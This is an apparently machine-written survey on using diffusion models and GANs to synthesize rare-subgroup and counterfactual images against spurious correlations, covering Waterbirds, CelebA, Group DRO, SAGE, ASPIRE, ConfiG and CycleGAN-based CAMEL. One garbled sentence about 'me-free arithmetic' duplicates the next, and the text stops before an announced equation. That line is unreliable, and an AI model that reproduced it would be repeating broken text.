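# Synthesizing rare-subgroup and counterfactual images with generative models for robust training

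## Rare subgroups, spurious cues and image generators

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label to a picture. It learns from pictures that people have labelled, and it can learn any pattern that predicts the labels, including patterns unrelated to what the label means. For example, cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a network trained on such photographs may treat grass as a sign of a cow and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Grass is here a spurious attribute, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Pictures of cows off grass and other animals on grass would correct the mistake, but they are rare in the data, and collecting more can be slow or impossible. Researchers have therefore tried to make them with generative models, which are programs that produce new pictures or alter existing ones.

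### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Much of this research reports results on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs from a standard collection of bird species and pasted each one onto a background from a separate library of scenes. Water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

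That makes 4,795 images in four groups, each containing all images that share one class label and one value of the spurious attribute. The counts below come from *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025). The accuracies are for the baseline in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

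| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |

Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the majority groups, which have the usual pairing of label and background. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups. The bias ratio is the share of training images in the majority groups, here (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795, or 0.95.

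Average accuracy hides most of the trouble. Weighting the four accuracies by group size gives 97.3%, which looks like a finished product. Now suppose the classifier had got every waterbird on land wrong. The average would have dropped by less than one point, to 96.5%. Worst-group accuracy is the test accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. It is 72.6% in the table and would be zero in the supposed case, so it registers the failure that the average misses. To measure it with any precision the test set needs enough rare images, and Sagawa and colleagues therefore split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in their validation and test sets. (The labels are not perfect. Jo and colleagues point out that three landbird species, among them the western meadowlark, carry the waterbird label in the standard version.)

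Why does ordinary training pick up the background? Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard procedure, looks for the network weights θ that minimize the average loss over all n training images:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here x is an image, y is its label, and the loss ℓ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Each image has weight 1/n, so at the start the 240 minority images make up only 5% of the objective. A rule that uses only the background classifies the other 4,555 correctly. This rule is easy to learn because forest and ocean differ in color and texture across most of the picture, while "waterbird" covers birds as different as puffins and pelicans. Once the network has learned it, 240 errors remain, which the network can remove either by learning what waterbirds look like or by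 memorizing the exceptions.

The network does learn something about birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a classifier on Waterbirds and then tested it on the same kind of birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% with the original backgrounds to 93.7% on grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey-background birds. Even a network trained without any minority images reached 94% on grey. The network therefore has the information about the bird, but the background outweighs it in the final layer. However, these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes many birds.

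### The other benchmarks

The second standard task is to classify celebrity portraits from CelebA as blond or not blond, with gender as the spurious attribute. The training set has 162,770 images: 71,629 of non-blond women, 66,874 of non-blond men, 22,880 of blond women and 1,387 of blond men. Unlike in Waterbirds, only one group is rare, and the non-blond images divide almost evenly by gender, so a bias ratio describes this dataset poorly. Blond men are about as small a share of the data as waterbirds on land (0.9% against 1.2%), but there are 25 times as many images of them, which matters a good deal for training a generator on the group.

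UTKFace holds about 20,000 faces labeled by age, gender and ethnicity. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (Basu, Gupta et al., 2026) uses a subset of it for gender prediction, in which most females are adults and most males are children. The paper also builds more biased versions of its datasets, with a bias ratio of 0.999. In a dataset the size of Waterbirds, that ratio would leave about five minority images in total.

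MetaShift groups ordinary photographs by the context in which an object appears. The usual task is to tell cats from dogs when the training cats are mostly indoors and the training dogs mostly outdoors. SpuCo Animals has four classes of ImageNet photographs: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. The spurious attribute is land or water for the birds and indoors or outdoors for the dogs. Unlike Waterbirds, neither dataset relies on pasted backgrounds, so both are useful for checking results from Waterbirds.

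### Methods that reuse the images at hand

The simplest response is to change how much each image counts. Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by 1/p, where p is its group's share of the training set. A waterbird on land then gets a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land a weight of 1.4, so the four groups contribute equally. Resampling instead draws from the four groups equally often, which gives the same objective on average. Subsampling discards images until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images on Waterbirds. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that these crude methods performed about as well as much more elaborate ones. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

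Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues adapted it to large neural networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. With n_g images in group g, the objective is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. Groups that stay difficult therefore gain influence, whereas reweighting fixes each group's influence in advance by its size, which is an imperfect guide to difficulty. A refinement adds a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, because small groups tend to show a larger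 gap between training and test. That term is about eight times larger for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land.

Group DRO needs a group label on every training image, but Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from Liu and colleagues, does not. JTT trains a first network with ERM, stops early, and collects the training images it misclassifies. It then trains a second network on the full set, with each misclassified image repeated λ times. The idea is that a network stopped early has learned little beyond the background rule, so its errors are mostly exceptions to that rule. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land (49 of 56), although they made up only 19.1% of the set. JTT still needs group labels on a validation set to choose λ and the stopping point. When Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped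 by 24 points.

Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), follows from the grey-background result. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network with ordinary ERM, discard its final linear layer, freeze the rest and fit a new final layer on a small set in which all groups are equally large. This is logistic regression on fixed features and takes minutes. They draw the balanced set from held-out validation images, fit the layer ten times on different random subsets and average the results. The rarest group limits the size of the balanced set, which makes it an obvious place to add generated images, as *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) does.

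### Why repeating 56 images invites memorization

All these methods except last-layer retraining on held-out data use the same 56 photographs of waterbirds on land. Under equal sampling, an epoch of 4,795 draws takes about 1,200 from each group, so each of these photographs is drawn about 21 times per epoch, while each photograph of a landbird on land is drawn about once every three epochs. Sagawa and colleagues ran their standard Waterbirds training for 300 epochs. Over that many epochs, equal sampling would show the network each of the 56 photographs about 6,400 times.

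A network with millions of weights can memorize 56 pictures without learning anything general about waterbirds. It can recognize one picture by a particular tangle of bamboo, which doesn't help it classify the next gull in a forest. A memorized group has perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy. In 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, an ERM classifier trained to convergence got 100% on every group of the Waterbirds training set but 60.0% on the worst group at test. Memorization also makes Group DRO less effective, because once the loss on every training image is near zero, the worst group's loss is too, and there is nothing left to minimize. On CelebA, the two methods tied at 41.1% on the worst group at test. Group DRO did much better than ERM there only after the researchers kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights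 or by stopping early.

But why should the network memorize the exceptions when it could learn the bird? Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, answer with a count of what each solution has to memorize. A large network can reach zero training error in many ways, and training tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. Memorizing an image takes weight. A network that relies on the background must memorize only the minority images. A network that relies on the bird must memorize every image in which the bird is hard to make out, and that is some fixed fraction of the whole training set. In a linear model they prove bounds on the squared size of the weights in each case:

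$$\|w_{\text{background}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{bird}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

Here n_min is the number of minority images, n is the number of all images, σ² is the scale of the image-specific noise that makes memorization possible, and the γs are constants. When n_min is much smaller than n and the background is a less noisy signal than the bird, training favors the solution that relies on the background. Reweighting does not help in this model, because weighted and unweighted training converge to the same decision boundary once the network can fit every training image.

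This seems to me-free arithmetic is also the best theoretical case for new images.

The same arithmetic is also the best theoretical argument for making new images. Multiplying a photograph's weight by 86 leaves n_min at 240. Adding a thousand distinct images of waterbirds on land raises n_min, so a model that relies on the background has more to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues did not test generated images, but two of their results are consistent with this argument. In simulations with perfectly balanced groups, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group. Subsampling, which restores balance by discarding majority images, also worked for large models where reweighting failed. Synthesis would restore balance by adding minority images, which keeps all the data. The argument assumes that the new images differ from one another, since near-copies of the original 56 would raise n_min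 but add little for the model to memorize.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows the same thing happening over the course of training. Its toy data has a core feature, a spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is quicker to learn, and noise unique to each example. Without the noise, the model learns the spurious feature first, then shifts to the core feature to fit the remaining exceptions. With the noise, it uses the noise to fit those exceptions, so the loss reaches zero without the model ever shifting to the core feature.

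Evidence from real networks is more mixed. *FairDropout* reports that on CelebA it takes fewer neurons to flip the prediction on a minority image than on other images. Switching those neurons off also harms worst-group test accuracy less than switching off the neurons critical to other groups, as one would expect if the former served single training images. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes by resampling and found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA collapsed as training went on, which they attributed to overfitting on blond men. They saw no such collapse on Waterbirds, where the classes are less unequal. Well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent most of the collapse on CelebA, so careful tuning can partly offset the harm from repeating images.

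Fifty-six pictures may also miss much of the variation within the group. Jo and colleagues rebuilt CelebA so that the blond men in training never wore glasses and those in the test set always did, and Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. A similar change to Waterbirds, with ducks and other waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test set, had a much smaller effect. A generator that has learned about glasses from other data can add them to the training images, which no weighting scheme can do.

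### How image generators work

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks with opposed objectives. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D receives real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between them on the objective

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

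so that D gets better at telling the two apart and G at producing images that D accepts. The results can be sharp, and one pass through G is enough to make a picture. Training is temperamental, though, and the generator may settle on a few kinds of image and ignore the rest. GAN-based work on spurious attributes usually trains the generator on the biased dataset itself, so it has only those images to learn from.

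A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs an encoder, which compresses an image into a distribution over short codes, with a decoder that rebuilds the image from a code. Its loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. Because of that penalty, decoding a random code gives a plausible new image, though VAE images tend to look blurry. The encoder makes VAEs useful for editing because it gives any real photograph a code that one can change and decode again.

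A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, one adds a known amount of random noise ε to an image, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy version z_t, the noise level t and an encoding c of the image's caption. The loss is the squared error of the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each step, guided by the text prompt. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in much of this research, does this on the compressed codes of a VAE, then decodes them to pixels. It was trained on an enormous collection of captioned images from the web, so it can in principle combine a duck with a bamboo forest however few such images Waterbirds contains.

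Its pictures do not look much like those of a particular dataset, however, so researchers often adapt the model first. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 768 by 768 matrix, that means training 6,144 numbers at rank 4 instead of the original 589,824. Textual inversion leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It adds a new word to the vocabulary and adjusts only that word's vector until prompts containing the word reproduce the example images. DreamBooth also ties an identifier such as "[V]" to a few example images, but it fine-tunes the generator itself. Its usual subject is one particular dog or backpack, shown in three to five pictures. Images of a group such as blond men vary much more, so Basu and colleagues split each group into clusters of similar images before applying DreamBooth.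 Luo and colleagues combine techniques by training new words and LoRA weights together.

### A new image or a counterfactual of an old one

Given the prompt "a waterbird in a forest", a diffusion model generates a new image of a rare group, showing a bird that never existed. A counterfactual image is a version of a given image that changes one chosen attribute and keeps everything that the attribute does not cause. For example, one can take a photograph of a gull over the sea and turn the sea into forest while leaving the gull unchanged. This is easy to define for Waterbirds, because anyone with the cut-outs can paste the same gull onto a second background. It is harder for portraits. Editing a blond woman into a blond man requires a different jaw, but whether the hair length should also change depends on what one thinks gender causes. Causal models are a way to specify such effects.

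Generating new images can add birds, poses and lighting that the dataset lacks. Editing cannot add a bird, but it can move the 1,057 waterbirds on water into forests, which yields 19 times as many different waterbirds on land as the training set has. Each edited image also has the same bird and label as its original, so a training method can penalize the classifier for predicting different labels for the two. A model working from a prompt may draw the wrong species or put the bird on water instead of land. An editing model may repaint the shoreline and also alter the bill, which helps identify the bird as a gull.

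## Finding the missing subgroups and deciding how many images to make

When every training image has a label for the spurious attribute, finding the gap is a matter of counting. One tabulates the groups, takes the largest as the target and subtracts. With n_g images in group g, the shortfall is

$$s_g = \max_h n_h - n_g$$

*Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses the same rule to top up the rarer classes in a skin-lesion dataset. In Waterbirds the largest group is the 3,498 landbirds on land, which gives these counts:

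| Group | Real images | Images to make | Synthetic per real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0 | 0 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3,314 | 18.0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 3,442 | 61.5 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2,441 | 2.3 |
| Total | 4,795 | 9,197 | 1.9 |

The filled training set would have 13,992 images, two-thirds of them synthetic. CelebA is short 123,746 images in total, including 70,242 of blond men.

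Much of this work is unrelated to the spurious attribute. Waterbirds on water are a majority group, and they need 2,441 more images only because landbirds outnumber waterbirds. Balancing each class separately is enough to break the link between bird and background, and it takes 3,314 more landbirds on water and 1,001 more waterbirds on land, or 4,315 images in all. About 77% of the birds on each background would then be landbirds, so the background would no longer help to predict the label. Class weights of about 3 to 1 can correct for the remaining class imbalance.

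These counts include only usable images, so more images have to be generated. Basu and colleagues generated 5,000 images per group and kept the 75% that scored best on an automatic check. At that rate, getting 9,197 usable images would mean generating about 12,300.

### Filling the gaps or adding a balanced set

The alternative to filling the gaps is to generate the same number of images for every group and add them all to the real data. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) compared the two approaches using the same total number of synthetic images. Dividing the 9,197 synthetic Waterbirds images equally would give each group about 2,299. The land backgrounds would then have 5,797 landbirds and only 2,355 waterbirds. The bias ratio would drop from 0.95 to 0.65, whereas filling the gaps lowers it to 0.5.

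Adding a balanced set also avoids linking background to bird type within the synthetic images, an advantage these counts don't show. Gap-filling adds no landbirds on land, because that group needs no more images, so every synthetic image with a land background shows a waterbird. A classifier that can tell synthetic images from real ones could learn that a synthetic image on land means a waterbird. The real images still link background to bird type after a balanced set is added.

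The table gives worst-group accuracy for both approaches. The results from Qraitem and colleagues are averages over several bias ratios, up to 0.999.

| Dataset and source | No synthetic images | Gaps filled | Balanced set added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpuCo Animals (Qraitem and colleagues) | 30.6% | 59.5% | 48.9% |
| CelebA-HQ (Qraitem and colleagues) | 54.2% | 64.9% | 60.1% |
| UTKFace (Qraitem and colleagues) | – | 36.5% | 40.2% |
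| Waterbirds (Basu and colleagues) | 63.7% | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| CelebA (Basu and colleagues) | 47.8% | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| UTKFace (Basu and colleagues) | 74.3% | 70.4% | 74.8% |

Filling the gaps did clearly better on SpuCo Animals and somewhat better on CelebA-HQ, a high-quality subset of CelebA where the task was to detect smiling and gender was the spurious attribute. The first UTKFace difference means little because both scores have an uncertainty of ten points or more. Neither approach helped on CelebA. In both papers, training on synthetic and real images in separate stages gave much higher scores on most of these datasets, so the choice between filling and adding probably matters less than how the model is trained on the resulting data.

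### How many images help

There is no particular reason to use the size of the largest group as the target. Basu and colleagues varied the total number of images they generated for Waterbirds from 5,000 to 20,000, and worst-group accuracy stayed between 87.8% and 89.3%, so 1,250 attempts per group worked about as well as 5,000. They had adapted their generator to at most 100 real images of each group, so the extra images may have added little variety.

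Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, tested a wider range of ratios, but for rare classes rather than groups within a class. They fine-tuned a diffusion model with LoRA on about 50 images of a rare class, either cracks in magnetic tiles or a rare finding in chest X-rays, then added 0.5 to 20 synthetic images per real one. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of true cases found (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision). Among the mixed training sets, F1 was highest at four synthetic images per real one in both tasks. For cracks, it rose from 0.051 without synthetic images to 0.296 at that ratio, then fell to 0.235 at twenty. For X-rays, it rose from 0.193 to 0.686, then fell to 0.537.

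Recall for cracks kept rising up to a ratio of twenty, so precision must have fallen as the classifier produced more false positives. Some of the X-ray gain may also come from the classifier predicting positives more readily. The area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on the decision threshold, fell from 0.846 to 0.677 at the ratio where F1 was best. For cracks, a classifier trained with synthetic positives alone beat every mixture, with an F1 of 0.310. The best ratio therefore looks less settled than the two matching peaks suggest. Still, Waterbirds would need 61 synthetic images per real one for waterbirds on land, which is far outside the range this experiment tested.

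### Clustering image features to find rare groups

Without group labels, the first step is to work out which combinations are rare. Generating more images of each class without knowing this can do harm. *ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) tested a general-purpose diffusion augmentation on four datasets with nine training methods. The augmentation lowered worst-group accuracy in all 36 cases. The generated images resembled the training set, so they mostly repeated its common combinations.

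Luo and colleagues' method, SAGE, looks for rare groups by clustering. CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, first turns each training image into a vector. Luo and colleagues assume that images sharing a conspicuous background or other cue have nearby vectors. SAGE then clusters the vectors of each class separately by affinity propagation, which picks some images as exemplars and assigns every other image to one of them. The similarity of two images is the negative squared distance between their vectors. For each pair, the algorithm repeatedly updates one score for how well the second image would serve as the first's exemplar, compared with other candidates, and another for how much the remaining images support the second as an exemplar. The user does not set the number of clusters, although a parameter influences it.

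On CelebA, a table of pairwise similarities for the non-blond faces alone would have about 19 billion entries. Luo and colleagues therefore cluster only 10,000 widely spread images from each class, then assign each remaining image to the nearest exemplar.

Each cluster then gets a new word in the generator's vocabulary, and the word starts out with the meaning of "photo". Luo and colleagues train these words, along with the LoRA weights, on captions of the form "a photo of [class label], [cluster word]". Afterwards the generator can draw a waterbird in the style of any waterbird cluster.

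The next step is to favor the small clusters, but clustering can split a set of near-identical images into several pieces, each of which then looks rare. Suppose 50 similar images end up in two clusters of 25. With weights of one over cluster size, the two together get 1/25 + 1/25 = 0.08, four times the 0.02 of a single cluster of 50. In general, a split into m equal parts inflates the weight by m². SAGE therefore merges words of the same class whose learned vectors have a cosine similarity greater than β times the average for that class. Merging is transitive: if A merges with B and B with C, all three form one group. The probability of generating an image for word t_k in merged group G_m is

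$$P(t_k) = \frac{1}{|G_m|} \cdot \frac{N(G_m)^{-1}}{\sum_{G'} N(G')^{-1}}$$

where N(G) is the number of training images in a merged group, |G_m| is the number of words in it, and the sum runs over the merged groups of all classes. A merged group of 25 images gets ten times as many synthetic images as one of 250, shared equally among its words.

SAGE generates as many images as the training set contains, 4,795 for Waterbirds. It doesn't aim for equal group sizes, as filling each group's shortfall would. If the merged groups were the four true groups, it would make about 3,491 waterbirds on land, 1,063 landbirds on water, 185 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on land. With the real images included, the land backgrounds would hold 3,554 landbirds and 3,547 waterbirds, and the water backgrounds 1,247 and 1,242. The background would then carry almost no information about the label, with about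 half as many generated images as filling every gap would take. That near-perfect balance is a coincidence of the Waterbirds group sizes, and SAGE's actual clusters are much finer than these four groups.

SAGE also generates a second synthetic set to replace the group-balanced real images in last-layer retraining. This set has the same number of images for each merged group, because drawing groups at random could leave so small a set unbalanced. With 8, 12 or 16 images per merged group, the Waterbirds set has 312, 468 or 624 images, which implies 39 merged groups. Luo and colleagues then refit the final layer on this set, and the full method reaches 89.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

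Luo and colleagues checked whether the clusters follow the spurious attribute by clustering the training and validation images together and computing purity, the share of images whose spurious attribute is the most common one in their cluster. Purity was 93.7% on Waterbirds, 98.2% on CelebA and 72.5% on MetaShift. Putting each class into a single cluster would give 86%, 58% and 63%, so only the CelebA clusters improve on that baseline by a wide margin. Even there, high purity doesn't mean the clustering found the rare group. Blond men are under 1% of the images, so grouping all of them with blond women would lower purity by less than one point. Two Waterbirds clusters of 25 images each provide more direct evidence, because the pictures generated for them show birds on the unusual background.

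A rare cluster may also reflect pose or lighting rather than the spurious attribute, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a small cluster of gulls in flight at dusk would get many synthetic images, probably most of them over water, which would strengthen the usual pairing of waterbirds with water. A cue that CLIP barely detects, such as a small watermark, might not shape the clusters at all. β also has to be chosen. It was 2.5 on Waterbirds and 4.0 on the other two datasets, and it isn't obvious how to set it for new data without group labels.

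Clustering also cannot find a group with no images. In the MetaShift version that Luo and colleagues used, every training cat is on a bed or sofa and every dog is with a bench or bike. No cluster shows a cat with a bike, so SAGE has no description of one. SAGE still improved worst-group accuracy on this dataset, perhaps because more variety helps even without the missing combinations.

### Removing objects to see what the classifier relies on

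ASPIRE looks for the cue in the classifier's mistakes, so it needs no images of the rare group. Ghosh and colleagues first train a classifier with ERM and randomly sample training images that it classifies correctly, assuming that most of these show the usual pairing. (The paper's introduction describes them as misclassified images, but its method section and algorithm use correctly classified ones.) A captioning model describes each image. GPT-4 then lists the objects and background in the caption, except whatever corresponds to the class label, and suggests a contrasting background. For an image of a dog sled captioned "A man with two dogs and a sled in the snow", it lists the man, the dogs and the snow, and proposes a desert.

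ASPIRE tests these one at a time. To remove the dogs, one model finds them, a second traces their outline and a third fills in the area they occupied. To change the background, the image editor InstructPix2Pix turns the snow into desert. If the classifier no longer recognizes the dog sled, ASPIRE treats the removed object or background as a suspected spurious attribute and keeps the edited image. After merging similar phrases such as "dog" and "two dogs", it selects the three most frequent suspected attributes for each class. It then uses textual inversion to adapt Stable Diffusion to the matching edited images and generates new pictures for training.

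Ghosh and colleagues added as many synthetic images as there were minority images, so Waterbirds got only 240, compared with 9,197 under the shortfall rule. They also used CelebA, the dog images from SpuCo Animals, and Hard ImageNet, which has 15 classes with strong spurious cues and no minority images in training. For Hard ImageNet, they added as many synthetic images as there were training images and collected a new test set with 25 usual and 25 unusual images per class. Worst-group accuracy rose with all nine training methods on all four datasets. The table shows results for four of the methods before and after adding the synthetic images.

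| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCo dogs | Hard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.4 → 78.7% | 43.4 → 50.5% | 42.3 → 51.6% | 12.6 → 50.1% |
| JTT | 86.7 → 90.2% | 81.1 → 85.7% | 73.0 → 75.5% | 63.5 → 65.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 81.7 → 85.3% | 80.5 → 85.5% | 78.8 → 84.2% | 33.3 → 37.5% |
| Group DRO | 91.4 → 92.8% | 88.9 → 90.1% | 75.4 → 78.7% | 65.6 → 67.4% |

Outside Hard ImageNet, the gains are modest, and they shrink when the training method is already robust. The generated images did not make ERM competitive with Group DRO on any dataset. With ERM on Waterbirds, average accuracy also fell from 96.9% to 89.6%. The Hard ImageNet results are hard to interpret because the paper reports an average of 74.3% for the ERM classifier that scored 12.6% on the worst group. If that group were the unusual half of the test set, the average could not exceed 56.3%, so the two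 figures must be based on different groupings or weights.

Averaged over all datasets, worst-group accuracy was 71.8% with the full method, 70.7% without object removal and 66.4% without background changes. Training directly on the edited images, without generating new ones, gave 65.8%.

ASPIRE assumes that a caption mentions the cue and that the edit removes nothing else. If a classifier fails on an edited image because the edit damaged the main object or left a smear, ASPIRE would still attribute the failure to the removed item. Its suspected spurious cues for the class "space bar" include the keyboard, which is arguably part of what makes a space bar recognizable. Testing one item at a time can also miss interchangeable cues. If either dogs or snow is enough for the classifier to predict "dog sled", removing just one won't change the prediction. On three of the four datasets, Ghosh and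 colleagues used group labels to set the number of synthetic images, although they suggest searching over that number instead.

### Generating where a teacher and student disagree

A third approach uses a second classifier that does not share the bias. In knowledge distillation, a small network, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, removed some groups from the training data and examined where the student and teacher disagreed. They trained a student to tell men from women in CelebA-HQ using only young blond women and older men who were not blond. On the test set, 96% of its 2,351 disagreements with the teacher fell on groups absent from training. The figure was 94% for the birds in SpuCo Animals,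 although the absent groups made up only half of the test images.

Their method, ConfiG, searches for images that produce such disagreements. It takes a real photograph, finds a noise pattern from which Stable Diffusion can reconstruct it, and edits the prompt towards a different class y, so that a young blond woman becomes a man. Then it adjusts the starting noise and the text encoding to minimize

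$$f(x)_y^{\,2} + \big(1 - t(x)_y\big)^2$$

where x is the generated image, and f(x)_y and t(x)_y are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to class y. The sum is small when the teacher is sure of the class and the student is sure that it is something else. A young blond man fits well, because the student takes youth and blond hair as signs of a woman. ConfiG makes one such image for each real one. A new student then trains on the enlarged set, seeing the synthetic version of an image half the time.

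The table gives worst-group accuracy for the faces and birds, and average accuracy for the third dataset, BAR. BAR shows six activities, such as climbing and fishing, set in different places for training and test. Diff-Mix is a competing method that edits images towards other classes without a teacher to guide the edit.

| Training images | CelebA-HQ | SpuCo birds | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 53.4% | 13.0% | 37.7% |
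| With Diff-Mix | 70.6% | 32.1% | 59.3% |
| With ConfiG, disagreement search only | 71.1% | 21.6% | 39.4% |
| With ConfiG, change of class only | 87.0% | 33.2% | 44.1% |
| With ConfiG, both steps | 88.2% | 39.5% | 58.7% |
| Teacher | 91.9% | 93.8% | 95.7% |

On the faces, nearly all of the gain comes from changing the class by prompt, which doesn't involve disagreement. Turning a young blond woman into a man automatically produces a missing group, as long as the edit doesn't change age or hair. The search for disagreement adds six points on the birds and almost fifteen on BAR. But on the worst group of birds, the student is still 54 points behind its teacher. Mixing pairs of training images, a standard augmentation, raised the ConfiG score on that group to 51.6%.

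All this depends on a teacher that does not use the spurious attribute. A teacher that also relied on the background would make the same mistake as the student on a duck in a forest, so the search would miss that image. Popp and colleagues tried a weaker teacher on CelebA-HQ, with 75.7% worst-group accuracy. ConfiG still raised the student's average accuracy across groups from 83.4% to 90.2%, while with the stronger teacher it rose from 86.9% to 95.7%. The assumption is reasonable when a large general-purpose model such as CLIP already does the task well, and the student is then worth training because it takes less compute to run. A specialized task such as reading a rare kind of scan may have no such teacher.

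## Translating real images between subgroups with a GAN

In 2020, two years before the release of Stable Diffusion, researchers began training GANs to turn real images from common groups into images of rare ones. They had no large text-to-image model to start from, so they had to train the GAN on the biased dataset itself.

*Contrastive Examples for Addressing the Tyranny of the Majority* (Sharmanska, Hendricks and colleagues, 2020) uses StarGAN, a single network that translates images between several groups, to change a protected attribute such as gender in each training image while keeping the original label. In the combined training set of originals and copies, each label then appears equally often for men and women. The paper calls the copies "contrastive examples" because a strict counterfactual needs a causal model of what gender affects, which many applications lack.

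### How CycleGAN learns from unpaired images

Training a translator would be easy with pairs of photographs showing the same gull over the sea and in a forest, but nobody has such pairs. CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, needs only two unordered sets of images. Let X be the waterbirds on water and Y the waterbirds on land. One generator, G, turns images from X into images like those in Y, and a second, F, goes the other way. Each set has its own discriminator, and the adversarial loss for G is the usual GAN objective, except that G starts from a photograph in X instead of random numbers. The discriminator for Y only judges whether an image looks like a member of Y, so no photograph needs a partner. But G could satisfy it by ignoring the input and drawing any plausible bird in a forest.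 The cycle loss discourages this by requiring that a round trip restore the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1$$

If G turned every gull into the same duck, F could not recover the original gull. The full objective adds the two adversarial losses to the cycle loss, which has a weight of 10. An optional identity loss penalizes G for altering an image that is already in Y. Without it, CycleGAN often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets.

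Zhu and colleagues tested the losses separately and together on a network that turned street photographs into maps labeling each pixel as road, building and so on. The network labeled 58% of pixels correctly with both losses and 10% with the cycle loss alone. With the adversarial loss alone it labeled 53% correctly, but it produced the same map for every photograph.

The adversarial and cycle losses together do not determine which output belongs to which input. Suppose G turned every gull over the sea into a duck in a forest and every duck over the sea into a gull in a forest, and F reversed the swap. If gulls and ducks were equally common, the outputs would still have the right distribution, and every round trip would recover the original image. Moriakov (2020) proved in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* that such rearrangements leave both losses unchanged, and showed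 that networks can learn them in practice.

### CAMEL's translators and losses

*Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CAMEL (CycleGAN Augmented Model Patching), a full training method built around these translators.

The first stage trains a separate CycleGAN for each class. On Waterbirds, one learns to move landbirds between land and water, and the other does the same for waterbirds. Since the second one never sees a landbird, its output should still show a waterbird. It learned from 56 images of each background, and the landbird translator from 184 of each. (The paper gives these two numbers in the opposite order, but the dataset has only 56 waterbirds on land.)

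The second stage trains the classifier. Each training image x passes through the translators to give one version for every subgroup of its class, including its own. For a gull over the sea, this means one generated sea version and one generated forest version. The classification part of the objective is a variant of Group DRO:

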